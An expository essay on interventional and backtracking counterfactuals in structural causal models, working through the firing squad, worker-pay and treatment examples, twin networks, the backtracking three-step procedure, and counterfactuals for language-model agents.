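# Interventional and backtracking counterfactuals, and which one an AI system should compute

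## What a counterfactual question leaves open

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. The "if" clause is called the antecedent. A patient relies on a counterfactual when she credits an aspirin with curing her headache, and so does a loan applicant who wonders whether another 5,000 in savings would have changed the bank's decision. A computer with a model of what causes what can answer such a question in two ways. An interventional counterfactual makes the antecedent true directly and leaves its causes alone. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every causal law and changes earlier circumstances so that the antecedent is true. The two methods often give the same answer. A firing squad is the standard example of a case where they don't.

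### One execution, two answers

A court decides whether to order a prisoner's execution. A captain waits for the order and, if it comes, signals to two riflemen, A and B. Both shoot on the signal, and one bullet is enough to kill. The example is best known from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work it out under both readings. They write it as four equations over yes-or-no facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

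- C := U (the captain signals if the court gives the order, and not otherwise)
- A := C (rifleman A shoots if the captain signals)
- B := C (so does rifleman B)
- P := A or B (the prisoner dies if at least one of them shoots)

The sign := means that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. That day the court gave the order, so U, C, A, B and P all equal 1. Someone now asks whether the prisoner would be alive if A had not shot.

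The captain signalled, so by the first equation the court must have given its order. The interventional calculation keeps this value, U = 1, and replaces A := C with A := 0. The other three equations stay the same. Solving them in order gives C = 1, then B = 1, then P = (0 or 1) = 1. The answer is no, because rifleman B's bullet kills the prisoner.

The backtracking answer keeps all four equations. They have only two solutions, all ones or all zeros, because every variable takes the same value as the court's order. The antecedent, A = 0, rules out all ones. In the remaining solution, the captain gave no signal because the court gave no order, and B did not shoot either, so the answer is yes, the prisoner is alive.

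| | Court order (U) | Signal (C) | A shoots | B shoots | Prisoner dies (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Had A not shot, interventional | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Had A not shot, backtracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are correct, but they differ in why A didn't fire. In the interventional row, A disobeyed the captain or the rifle jammed. The equations have no variable for either possibility, so the reasoner has to overwrite one of the equations. In the backtracking row, A is still obedient but never got the signal.

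In an intermediate story, the court gave its order but the captain refused to pass it on. This replaces C := U with C := 0 and leaves A's equation alone. Now U = 1, but neither man shoots and the prisoner lives. Strictly, this answers another question ("had the captain not signalled"), yet it is a good account of how A might have come not to shoot. It breaks a law, as the interventional answer does, but agrees with the backtracking answer about the prisoner. Von Kügelgen and colleagues raise the same possibility, noting that anyone who decides that A would have held fire only if there had been no signal must then decide whether the captain disobeyed or the court gave no order. Whether the prisoner lives depends on how far upstream of A the difference begins.

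### A broken law or a different past

The court's order, U = 1, and the equations together entail A = 1, so adding the antecedent, A = 0, produces a contradiction. To avoid it, we must give up either one of the two equations that lead from the court to A's shot (C := U and A := C) or the assumption that the court gave its order. If we keep them all, no possible situation fits the antecedent. Every claim about what would happen in that situation is then trivially true, including both "the prisoner would be alive" and "the prisoner would be dead", which makes counterfactuals useless.

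Philosophers discussed this dilemma long before anyone wrote it in equations, because it arises in any deterministic world, one in which the laws of nature and the state of things at one time settle everything that follows. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr imagines that you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence. If determinism is true, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have had to be different, because together they entail the number of times you actually blinked. Yet it is natural to think that both would have been the same.

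Under determinism, as Lewis (1979) defines it in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, two possible worlds that both obey the laws perfectly are either always exactly alike or never exactly alike for any stretch of time. So if the laws hold without exception, a world with one extra blink today must have a past that differs from the real one at every moment.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the dilemma holds for deterministic models whether or not physics is deterministic, and the firing squad is such a model. A different past is also a much smaller change in a model than in Lewis's definition, because the model's history doesn't go back to the Big Bang. Its past consists only of the background facts the modeller chose to include, and the firing squad has exactly one.

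### The terms, in the same example

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of exogenous variables, endogenous variables and equations. The exogenous, or background, variables, written U, get their values from outside the model. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes them as background conditions for which the model encodes no explanatory mechanism. In the firing squad example, the only exogenous variable is the court's order. The endogenous variables, here C, A, B and P, get their values from the equations. Each has one equation, which gives its value from its direct causes and any background variables that affect it. For any given background values, the equations must have exactly one solution. They always do if no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables.

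The causal graph shows which variables depend on which others. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation includes it: U to C, C to A and B, and A and B to P. The graph omits the form of the equations, so it would look the same if the prisoner died only when both men shot.

We can add uncertainty to the model by assigning a probability to the background variable U. For example, the court might order an execution with probability 0.7. Every other fact in the model follows from U, so this number determines all their probabilities. It is also enough to distinguish operations that are easy to confuse.

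Conditioning means updating probabilities after learning a fact. It changes neither the equations nor any fact. Suppose an observer who cannot see the yard knows the rules but not the court's decision, and then learns only that A did not shoot. She can infer from A = 0 that there was no signal and hence no order, so B did not shoot either, and P(dead | A = 0) = 0.

An intervention, written do(A = 0), replaces the equation for A with the constant 0, so A no longer depends on its causes. For example, someone takes away A's ammunition before the court has decided. A's failure to shoot is then no evidence about the court's decision. The prisoner dies only if B shoots, and B shoots exactly when the court gives the order, so P(dead | do(A = 0)) = 0.7.

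A counterfactual adds knowledge of what happened. The prisoner is dead and the captain signalled, so the court gave its order. The interventional counterfactual uses that knowledge in the altered model, which raises the probability of death from 0.7 to 1. The backtracking counterfactual gives a probability of 0.

That last figure is the same as the figure for conditioning, but backtracking is a different calculation. An observer who has already seen A shoot cannot condition on A not having shot, because the two together have probability zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Backtracking avoids this problem by using two backgrounds at once, the actual U = 1 and an alternative U* = 0. In general, it also needs a rule for how plausible each alternative background is, given the actual one. That need is not apparent in the firing squad example because its single yes-or-no background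 variable leaves only one alternative.

Much of the technical literature uses the word "counterfactual" more narrowly. Pearl defines "Y would be y had X been x in situation U = u" as the solution for Y once a constant has replaced the equation for X. Under that definition, every counterfactual is interventional, and the only answer in the firing squad example is "no, he would still be dead." The definition is precise and very useful, but it removes the ambiguity by stipulation, so a reader who meets it first may never notice that the question was ambiguous.

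### Where the two readings come from

The interventional reading descends from the philosopher David Lewis. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* and in the 1979 article, he evaluated a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the antecedent holds. Lewis takes a world where President Nixon never presses the nuclear button and asks what would have happened if he had. One candidate world matches the original perfectly until shortly before Nixon presses the button, when a "tiny miracle" occurs. Perhaps a few extra neurons fire in his brain, against the laws of the original world. In another candidate there is no miracle, and so, by Lewis's definition of determinism, the past differs throughout. Lewis counts the first as more similar to the original, on what he calls the standard way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals. He allowed that some contexts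 favour backtracking, but asked his readers to set those contexts aside.

Pearl kept the past fixed and defined the miracle exactly. In 2013 he repeats the remark that "Lewis's elusive 'miracles' are replaced by principled mini-surgeries", meaning that one equation is replaced by a constant. We no longer need to judge the overall similarity of whole worlds, because the equations show which mechanism to cut and what follows from cutting it. However, Pearl still resolves the dilemma as Lewis does, by letting a law be broken so that the past stays the same.

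Backtracking had defenders for years but no equally general calculus. Dorr argues against Lewis that if an event had gone differently, the laws would still have held and history would have been different all the way back, but that the difference would typically have been very slight until shortly before the event. Others gave rules for particular kinds of backtracking, mostly for yes-or-no variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues claim the first general formal semantics for backtracking counterfactuals in structural causal models, along with a procedure for computing them. They offer it as a companion to Pearl's account and see each as suited to different reasoning tasks. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, start from the same contrast between replacing an equation and varying the background, then limit which background conditions may vary.

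### Why an AI system needs to be told

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a causal model as entailing the truth value, or the probability, of counterfactual claims about a system. For the firing squad, that is true only once somebody has chosen a reading of the counterfactual. The model is complete, since it has every equation and the facts of the day fix the value of every variable, and the English sentence is clear too. But a program that has both still cannot choose between "alive" and "dead". More data about courts and riflemen of this kind would not help, because the two answers are based on the same facts and equations.

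A program will still answer, using whichever reading its designers built in. This is usually the interventional one, and often nobody states it as a choice. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a textbook treatment for AI students, uses its own firing squad example. For the imagined scenario, it copies only the altered variable and its descendants, so the captain's order is the same in both scenarios. A student could work through the exercise without learning that anyone would answer differently. Research on language models can have the same default. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses Pearl's framework to define counterfactual reasoning, then measures whether models can do it in context. This makes the experiment clean, but a good score cannot show whether a model would recognise a request for the backtracking answer.

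The choice between readings can affect who is held responsible. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) includes a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. With Suzy's throw held fixed, the bottle would have shattered even if Billy had not thrown, so his throw does not seem to be a cause. But the paper also considers an ordering of possible situations in which the closest one without Billy's throw is one where neither of them throws. The bottle survives there, so Billy's throw counts as a cause under the paper's definition. This ordering is stipulated, and an equally possible ordering, in which the closest situation is one where only Billy refrains, would clear him again. An AI system that assigns responsibility would need a source for the ordering it uses.

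People usually choose between the two readings by drawing on some knowledge of how the antecedent would have come about. Von Kügelgen and colleagues imagine a historian of the execution. If she believes that A might well have defied the captain, disobedience is the smaller change to history, and she concludes that the prisoner would have died anyway. If she believes that A always obeyed, she looks further back, to the captain and the court. Neither belief appears in the four equations or in the wording of the question, so an AI system that receives only those has to get the belief, or an explicit instruction about which reading to use, from the person who asks.

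## Computing the interventional answer

Suppose the person asking has settled on the interventional reading. Pearl then gets from the model and the facts to an answer in three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence about what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables, from P(U) to P(U | evidence).
2. Action: replace the equation for the antecedent variable with the constant that the antecedent specifies.
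3. Prediction: solve the altered equations using the updated background.

In Pearl's temporal interpretation, abduction explains the past, action changes history just enough to make the antecedent true, and prediction works out what follows. The firing squad calculation used all three steps, but abduction was trivial because the court's order was the only background fact. Each step involves more calculation in a model with numbers.

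### A worked example

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use three equations:

- X := U_X
- Y := X + U_Y
- Z := X + Y + U_Z

The three background variables are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). For example, let X be a worker's skill, Y her training and Z her pay, all measured relative to the average. Skilled workers get more training, and both skill and training raise pay.

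For one worker, X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would her skill and pay have been if her training had been 3?

The abduction step finds each U by subtraction. The first equation gives U_X = 1, the second gives U_Y = 2 − 1 = 1, and the third gives U_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The action step replaces Y := X + U_Y with Y := 3. Prediction then gives X* = 1 and Z* = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, where the asterisks mark counterfactual values. Her pay would have been one unit higher and her skill the same. Backtracking may give a different figure for pay.

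Two calculations for other questions also involve Y = 3. We condition on Y = 3 when all we know about a worker is that her training is 3. Training is the sum of U_X and U_Y, which vary equally, so we expect each to be half of the 3. Her expected skill is 1.5 and her expected pay is 1.5 + 3 + 0 = 4.5. The intervention do(Y = 3), with no observation, describes an employer who gives everyone 3 units of training regardless of skill. Training is then no evidence of skill, so expected skill is 0 and expected pay is 3.

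| | Mean of X | Mean of Z | Variance of X | Variance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on Y = 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| do(Y = 3), no observation | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Counterfactual, given (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

(Von Kügelgen and colleagues print 0.5 for the variance of Z under conditioning, but U_Z alone contributes 1, so the correct value is 1.5.)

The intervention and the counterfactual both happen to give 3 for pay, because this worker's skill is one unit above average, her U_Z is one unit below, and the two cancel. If her actual pay had been 4, abduction would have given U_Z = 1 and the counterfactual would have been 5, while do(Y = 3) would still have given 3. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe the difference as the "all else being equal" part of a counterfactual question. An intervention uses the prior distribution of the background,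 which describes a population, while a counterfactual uses the posterior distribution, which also reflects what happened in one case.

Abduction can reverse the verdict on an action. The tutorial *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a treatment that prevents blindness in most patients but causes it in the 1% who have a rare condition. Without treatment, the 1% keep their sight and everyone else goes blind. Treating everyone therefore leaves 1% of patients blind, compared with 99% if nobody is treated. But suppose a patient had the treatment and went blind. Abduction shows that she has the rare condition and would have kept her sight without the treatment, so the treatment harmed her even though treating everyone is a better policy than treating nobody.

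### The twin network

Abduction is easy with three equations, but *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), which applies counterfactuals to medical diagnosis, describes it as intractable in general for large, densely connected models. An alternative is the twin network, introduced by Balke and Pearl in 1994, which combines the actual and imagined situations in one larger model. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains how to construct it.

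For the worker, we first copy X, Y and Z to make X*, Y* and Z*. Both sets share the same background variables, so U_X feeds X and X*, and U_Z feeds Z and Z*. We then delete the arrows into Y* and set it to 3. Finally, we use ordinary conditioning on the observed values in the original half to compute the probabilities of X* and Z*. This also updates U_X and U_Z, which the copy shares, so we don't need a separate abduction step.

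A twin network is bigger than the original. How much computation an exact answer takes depends heavily on a network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled its connections are. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that a twin network's treewidth is at most twice the original's plus one. This limits the increase, but computation can grow exponentially with treewidth, so doubling the treewidth may still make the calculation much slower.

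The twin network diagram can also mislead. It shows X and X* as two variables, but X* is not downstream of Y*, so the two are always equal. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) gives an example in which this duplication makes two variables look dependent when they are independent. Merging the duplicates helps, and *Counterfactual diagnosis* also uses merging to reduce calculation.

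### What the surgery changes and what it needs

Only descendants of the antecedent can change. Replacing Y's equation affects Z, which depends on Y, but it cannot affect X. The evidence, Y = 2, helps determine the background, but the antecedent, Y* = 3, does not. The method therefore suits questions about what extra training would have done for the worker, but not about how she might have come to have more training.

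An interventional answer always exists in an acyclic model, one without causal loops, because replacing an equation with a constant only removes arrows and cannot create a loop. The antecedent can therefore set a variable to any value in its range, even one that the original equations would never produce. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) relies on the same fact for programs in ProbLog, a language that combines logical rules with probabilities. Twin networks work for a ProbLog program only if it has a unique solution, which an acyclic program always has.

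However, the method needs the equations themselves, and experiments often cannot supply them. Suppose a huge randomised trial of the blindness treatment finds that 1% of treated patients and 99% of untreated patients go blind. These two models both fit the trial perfectly:

| Share of patients who go blind | Only if treated | Only if untreated | Either way | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutorial's model | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
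| An alternative model | 0% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

In the tutorial's model, a patient who went blind after treatment would have kept her sight without it, whereas in the alternative model she would have gone blind anyway. Enrolling more patients would not show which model is right, because, as Pearl notes of this kind of question, nobody can test the same patient both with and without treatment. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) makes the same point with a two-variable model. *Counterfactual Probabilities* shows that a reasoner can compute a precise answer from probabilities for the underlying mechanisms, but only upper and lower bounds from the conditional probabilities of what can be observed. For this patient, the bounds are 0 and 1, so her chance of going blind without treatment could be any value.

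The Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns three levels of question, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) lists as seeing, doing and imagining. Under the theorem, complete knowledge of one level does not in general answer questions at the next.

Pearl points out, however, that in linear systems, experiments can determine the expected value of a counterfactual whenever they can determine the average effect. The worker's case is linear, so if a trial shows that each unit of training adds one unit of pay, one more unit of training would have raised her pay from 2 to 3, whatever her background values. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) examines which counterfactual distributions an experimenter could physically sample. She can sample some of them by altering the information that a later mechanism receives about X without altering X itself, for instance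 by changing the name on a job application but not the applicant.

The equations don't have to be deterministic. According to Lange and Kording, the method needs unobserved variables whose inferred values carry over to the imagined case, and a model with probabilistic mechanisms can have those too. This widens the choice of models, but it doesn't show which of two models that fit the same trial is correct.

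### Combinations that nobody has seen

Surgery can also create situations unlike anything in the data. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, imagine a fast bus that brakes suddenly, making one passenger, Tom, fall and injure another, Jerry. The interventional answer is that Jerry would not have been hurt if Tom had not fallen, but this requires Tom to stand still while the bus brakes hard. That may be physically impossible, and records of real bus journeys probably contain no such case, so a model that learned its equations from those records may predict badly. Hao and colleagues consider this a substantial risk in healthcare and autonomous driving. They also question whether the imagined case is relevant to blame, since the braking left Tom no alternative.

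The firing squad shows how large the error can be. Suppose a program learns the equation for the prisoner's death from execution records. In every record, either both riflemen shot and the prisoner died, or neither shot and he lived. "Dies if A or B shoots" fits these records, but so does "dies only if A and B both shoot". If B had shot but A had not, the prisoner would have died under the first equation and lived under the second. The records give the program no evidence for choosing between the equations, however many executions they cover.

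The reply is that people who ask about manipulation are asking about exactly these combinations. Someone considering unloading A's rifle needs to know what happens when the captain signals and A doesn't shoot, not what happens on a day with no signal. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote the philosopher James Woodward making a similar point, that backtracking counterfactuals suit questions about how the past would have had to differ, while non-backtracking ones suit questions about whether one thing causes another. Hao and colleagues concede that interventional counterfactuals give insight into the consequences of hypothetical actions. They claim only that their own method, which also lets some earlier events change so that the bus slows gradually, is better for certain purposes.

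I think the reply is right about the question, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

That requires someone to run the experiment with an unloaded rifle, or to know independently that one bullet is enough to kill. Lange and Kording report that critics have also objected that in some real systems, no physical intervention could change one mechanism and leave the others alone, so such an experiment would be impossible.

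### What a language-model agent would have done

The same three steps apply to an AI agent that chooses its actions by generating text. Someone who has watched the agent act in one situation may want to know what it would have done in another. The antecedent sets the new situation directly, without specifying how the agent would have got there, so the question is interventional. The background is the randomness in the agent's choice.

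A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier methods treat the choice of each token as a calculation that adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. Abduction infers which random numbers could have produced the observed token, and prediction reuses them in the new situation. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that reusing these numbers always makes the observed token more likely, even if it means something else in the new situation.

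Their example is a text adventure. In the woods, an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the jungle, a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it, while options 1 and 3 are cautious. The token-level method raises the probability of option 2 in the jungle because the agent chose option 2 in the woods, so the agent's caution with the bear increases the predicted chance of recklessness with the lion.

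Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of an action in its situation, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Abduction updates the background using the observed meaning rather than the observed token. The next step computes how likely each meaning is in the new situation. The last step converts meanings back into actions, weighting each action by how likely the agent was to choose it anyway and how well it fits the meaning.

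Suppose the agent would ordinarily choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If its behaviour with the bear raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.9, the cautious options, 1 and 3, share that 0.9 in their original ratio of 2 to 3. The new probabilities are 0.36, 0.1 and 0.54. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging such answers over the prior distribution of the background gives the agent's ordinary probabilities. The method needs only samples of the agent's output, not access to the model's internals.

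They tested it in three settings. For MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with labels for unethical behaviour, they give only illustrative cases. In one, the agent chose an action labelled as physically harmful. Their method raised the probability of other harmful actions in a new scene, while the token-level method favoured the option with the same number.

For the other two tests, the table gives the share of cases in which the most probable meaning changed. In one, the researchers altered a model's internal representations to turn biographies of men into biographies of women, and checked in 250 cases whether the profession stayed the same. In the other, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. The meanings came either from a classifier trained on human labels or from categories identified using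 another language model.

| Test and model | Trained classifier: abstract | Trained classifier: token-level | Discovered categories: abstract | Discovered categories: token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% | 41% | 67% |

The gaps are large, but the method carries over the same meaning that this measure checks, so it has some built-in advantage. A low rate of change does not prove accuracy either, because a new situation sometimes should change what an agent does, and there is no independent record of what the agent would have done. Two other results are less circular. The altered biographies used gendered pronouns about as often under both methods, so keeping the profession did not undo the intended change. Alternative continuations of the same case resembled one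 another more closely under the abstract method in 72% to 82% of comparisons. All the models were small by current standards.

Pona and colleagues acknowledge that drawing many samples takes a lot of computation and that a suitable set of meanings can be hard to define. The choice of meanings can change the answer. An auditor who classifies actions as cautious or courageous would carry different information into the new situation than one who classifies them as honest or dishonest, and the two could reach different predictions from the same log.

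## Computing the backtracking answer

The worker in the earlier example had skill 1, training 2 and pay 2. On the interventional reading, training of 3 would have raised her pay to 3 and left her skill unchanged. The backtracking reading keeps the equation that produced her training, Y := X + U_Y, so training of 3 requires a higher X or a higher U_Y. She might have been more skilled (X), or some other influence on her training might have been stronger (U_Y), such as a manager who likes sending people on courses. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore ask what would have been the case had we observed Y to be 3.

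The facts still give her actual background as U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. Any alternative background in which U_X* and U_Y* add up to 3 makes the antecedent true under the unchanged equations. There are infinitely many, of which these are three:

| What differs | U_X* | U_Y* | U_Z* | Skill X* | Pay Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
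| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first row matches the interventional answer. In the second row, pay rises by two units because skill raises it both directly and through training. U_Z could have been different too, although the antecedent gives no reason to think so.

The first row also shows why the two readings must give different answers for the firing squad but can agree in the worker's case. Training has its own background variable, U_Y, which affects other variables only through training, so changing U_Y has the same effects as intervening on training. Rifleman A has no such variable, so the only way to stop him from shooting without breaking a causal law is to change the court's order, which also stops rifleman B.

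### The three steps

The equations and the facts cannot rank the rows of the table. For that, the method needs the backtracking conditional, P_B(U* | U). This is a collection of probability distributions, one for each possible actual background u. Each gives the probability of every alternative background u*, before anyone has observed or supposed anything. Multiplying by the prior probability of the actual background gives a joint distribution over pairs:

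P_B(U*, U) = P(U) × P_B(U* | U)

Each pair determines two complete histories, because the same equations turn u into what happened and u* into what would have happened. Let z stand for the observed facts, x* for the antecedent and y* for the outcome in question. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Cross-world abduction: discard every pair in which u does not produce z or u* does not produce x*. Divide the probability of each remaining pair by their total, P_B(x*, z), so that they sum to 1. For a remaining pair, P_B(u*, u | x*, z) = P_B(u*, u) / P_B(x*, z).
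2. Marginalisation: for each u*, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. In symbols, P_B(u* | x*, z) = Σ_u P_B(u*, u | x*, z).
3. Prediction: solve the original equations for each u*, and add up the probabilities of those that produce y*. This gives P_B(y* | x*, z).

For continuous variables, integrals and probability densities take the place of sums and probabilities.

The backtracking computation replaces no equations, so it has no action step and keeps every arrow. It uses the antecedent during abduction instead, as evidence about the alternative background. Unlike in a twin network, the actual and imagined halves have separate sets of background variables, which the backtracking conditional connects.

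In the firing squad example, only the pair U = 1, U* = 0 fits both the facts and the antecedent, so it gets probability 1. This is true whether the probability of a change in the court's order under the backtracking conditional was 0.5 or 0.001, because the answer depends only on the relative plausibility of the backgrounds that fit the antecedent.

### The worker's expected pay

In the worker example, von Kügelgen and colleagues choose a backtracking conditional that gives the alternative value of each background variable a bell curve centred on the actual value. The variances are σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z², and a variable with a larger variance changes more readily.

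The facts fix the actual background at (1, 1, −1), so marginalisation has only one term to add. Let d be the part of the extra unit of training that comes from U_X. Then U_X* = 1 + d, and U_Y* = 1 + (1 − d). The probability density of this split is proportional to

exp( −d² / 2σ_X² − (1 − d)² / 2σ_Y² )

U_Z* has a separate factor, which does not depend on d and is centred on −1. The density peaks where the derivative of the exponent is zero, which means d / σ_X² = (1 − d) / σ_Y². Writing r for the ratio σ_X² / σ_Y², we get d = r/(1 + r). The density is a bell curve in d, so its peak is also its mean. Since Z* = X* + 3 + U_Z*, the expected values are:

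- X* = 1 + r/(1 + r)
- Z* = 3 + r/(1 + r)

If skill changes far less readily than the other influences on training, r is close to 0 and expected pay is close to 3. If the two change equally readily, r = 1 and expected pay is 3.5. Expected pay approaches 4 as r grows. Two analysts who agree about every equation and every fact can therefore correctly calculate different figures for this worker if they use different values of r.

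The variance of X* is σ_X²/(1 + r), and the variance of Z* is that amount plus σ_Z². With all three variances equal to 1, these come to 0.5 and 1.5, whereas the interventional answer had no uncertainty. The uncertainty arises because the backtracking conditional lets the worker's background vary even where the antecedent does not require it, although we know her actual background exactly. For example, if we suppose that her training had been 2, as it actually was, her expected pay is 2, but the variance is still 1.5. Someone who wants a single history can use the most probable alternative background, which in this example gives the same figures as the means.

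Conditioning on Y = 3 gave expected skill of 1.5 and variances of 0.5 and 1.5, exactly as backtracking does here, but expected pay of 4.5. The one-unit difference comes from U_Z. Conditioning uses the population average of 0, while backtracking remembers that this worker's U_Z was −1. (The figures for skill agree only because her U_X and U_Y happened to be equal.)

### Background variables that get no update

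Now suppose we know the worker's skill and training but not her pay. U_Z affects only pay, so neither the facts (X = 1, Y = 2) nor the antecedent (Y* = 3) is evidence about U_Z. With r = 1, expected skill is still 1.5, but the expected value of U_Z* is now 0, so expected pay is 4.5 instead of 3.5.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in general that if a background variable is not an ancestor of anything observed or supposed, its probabilities stay as they were before the question. They assume that the model has no causal loops, that the background variables are independent, and that each alternative value U_j* depends only on its own counterpart U_j. A reasoner can therefore ignore large parts of a model when updating. Even when their probabilities are not updated, U_Z and U_Z* can still differ between the two histories by as much as the backtracking conditional allows.

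For the bell curves, this has the odd consequence that the imagined workers differ from one another more than the real ones do, even before anyone has observed or supposed anything. U_Z has a variance of 1 in the population. U_Z* starts from U_Z and adds noise with variance σ_Z², so its variance is 1 + σ_Z².

That contradicts a lemma in the paper. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call a backtracking conditional symmetric if moving from u to u* is as probable as moving from u* to u, that is, P_B(u* | u) = P_B(u | u*). They claim this is equivalent to matching marginals, which means U* has the same overall distribution as U. The bell curves are symmetric, but their marginals don't match. A yes-or-no example is simpler. The court gives the order with probability 0.7. Suppose the alternative history reverses its decision with probability 0.1, whichever way it went. This rule is symmetric, but the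 probability of an order in the alternative history is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, not 0.7.

The converse of the lemma also fails. Suppose the alternative history includes an order with probability 0.7 whatever the actual decision was. The marginals now match, but moving from no order to an order has probability 0.7, and moving from an order to no order has probability 0.3.

The marginals are guaranteed to match if the joint distribution is symmetric, meaning that the pair (u*, u) is as probable as the same pair with its values swapped. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) defines symmetry this way. The three-step procedure doesn't depend on the lemma, so the worker's figures are still correct. But a designer who wants matching marginals has to use a different conditional, which changes the answer. For example, each U* could be normally distributed with mean ρ times its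 actual value and variance 1 − ρ², for some ρ between 0 and 1. The worker's expected skill would still be 1.5, but the mean of U_Z* would be −ρ, so her expected pay would be 4.5 − ρ.

Matching marginals are not always desirable. Park and colleagues imagine a disease that 90% of patients survive, and an alternative world in which the healthcare system has collapsed and only 60.1% do. A patient who actually survived has a two-thirds chance of surviving in the alternative world. The survival rates are meant to differ in this example, whereas the extra variation in the bell curves is a side effect that the designer may not have noticed.

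### Why the answers cannot reveal causal direction

The three steps use the equations only to turn a background into values for the endogenous variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that if two models produce the same values from every background, and share the same P(U) and P_B, they give the same backtracking answers even if their causal arrows point in different directions.

The example has two variables, X and Y, and one background variable, U. We can think of X and Y as two lights that are always both on or both off. X may power Y, Y may power X, or one switch may control both. Both lights are on today, so U = 1.

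| Wiring | Equations | Y, had X been off (interventional) | X, had Y been off (interventional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X powers Y | X := U, Y := X | off | on |
| Y powers X | Y := U, X := Y | on | off |
| One switch controls both | X := U, Y := U | on | on |

The interventional answers differ from row to row, so someone who knew both could work out the wiring. The backtracking answer is "off" to both questions in every row, because in all three models a light can be off only if U is 0. An electrician therefore couldn't use backtracking answers, however many, to work out which wire to cut.

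The philosopher Julian Reiss noticed the same limitation in historians' counterfactuals, which cannot distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause. As von Kügelgen and colleagues report, he argued in 2009 that these counterfactuals are backtracking ones. A historian keeps causal generalisations intact and considers only alternative circumstances that were likely.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also think backtracking counterfactuals should be easier to identify from data than interventional ones. If the answers depend only on the map from backgrounds to outcomes, a reasoner needs to know less than the full equations. I think this is true, but the saving is smaller than it may seem, because data about observed variables do not determine the map or the probabilities of the backgrounds. For example, the two models of the blindness treatment fit the same trial but give different answers about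 the patient who went blind. If the backtracking conditional changes who gets the treatment but not how each patient would respond to it, the two models give different answers about her under backtracking too.

### Antecedents that have no answer

An intervention can set a variable to any value in its range, but backtracking can only consider combinations of values that the laws allow. If Y := X, no background gives X and Y different values, so a question that supposes they differ has no backtracking answer. In the firing squad example, "had A not shot although the captain signalled" has no backtracking answer for the same reason. The first step would discard every pair of backgrounds and then have to divide by a total of zero.

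An antecedent is feasible if some permitted background produces it under the unchanged equations. The backtracking conditional determines which backgrounds are permitted, and it can exclude some that the laws would allow. For example, if a designer decides that the court's order may never differ between the two histories, even the simple antecedent "had A not shot" becomes infeasible. The user sees the same failure whether the model treats her antecedent as impossible or the designer has set the limits too tightly for her question, but the two cases need different remedies.

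Some formalisms hide this failure. *Causality Without Causal Models* uses Lewis's rule, which makes every counterfactual trivially true when no possible situation fits its antecedent. An undefined probability is more useful, as long as the program reports it as undefined and doesn't substitute a number.

### Both readings in one model

Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a way to answer such questions by combining the two readings. For each equation they add a regime variable, R, which is part of the background. If R has the value "obs" (for "observational"), the equation works as usual. Otherwise R has one of the values that the endogenous variable can take, and the variable simply takes that value. For rifleman A:

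- A := C if R_A = obs
- A := R_A otherwise

On the day of the execution, every regime variable was "obs". We can ask what would have happened if A had not shot, and choose how much to assume about why A didn't shoot.

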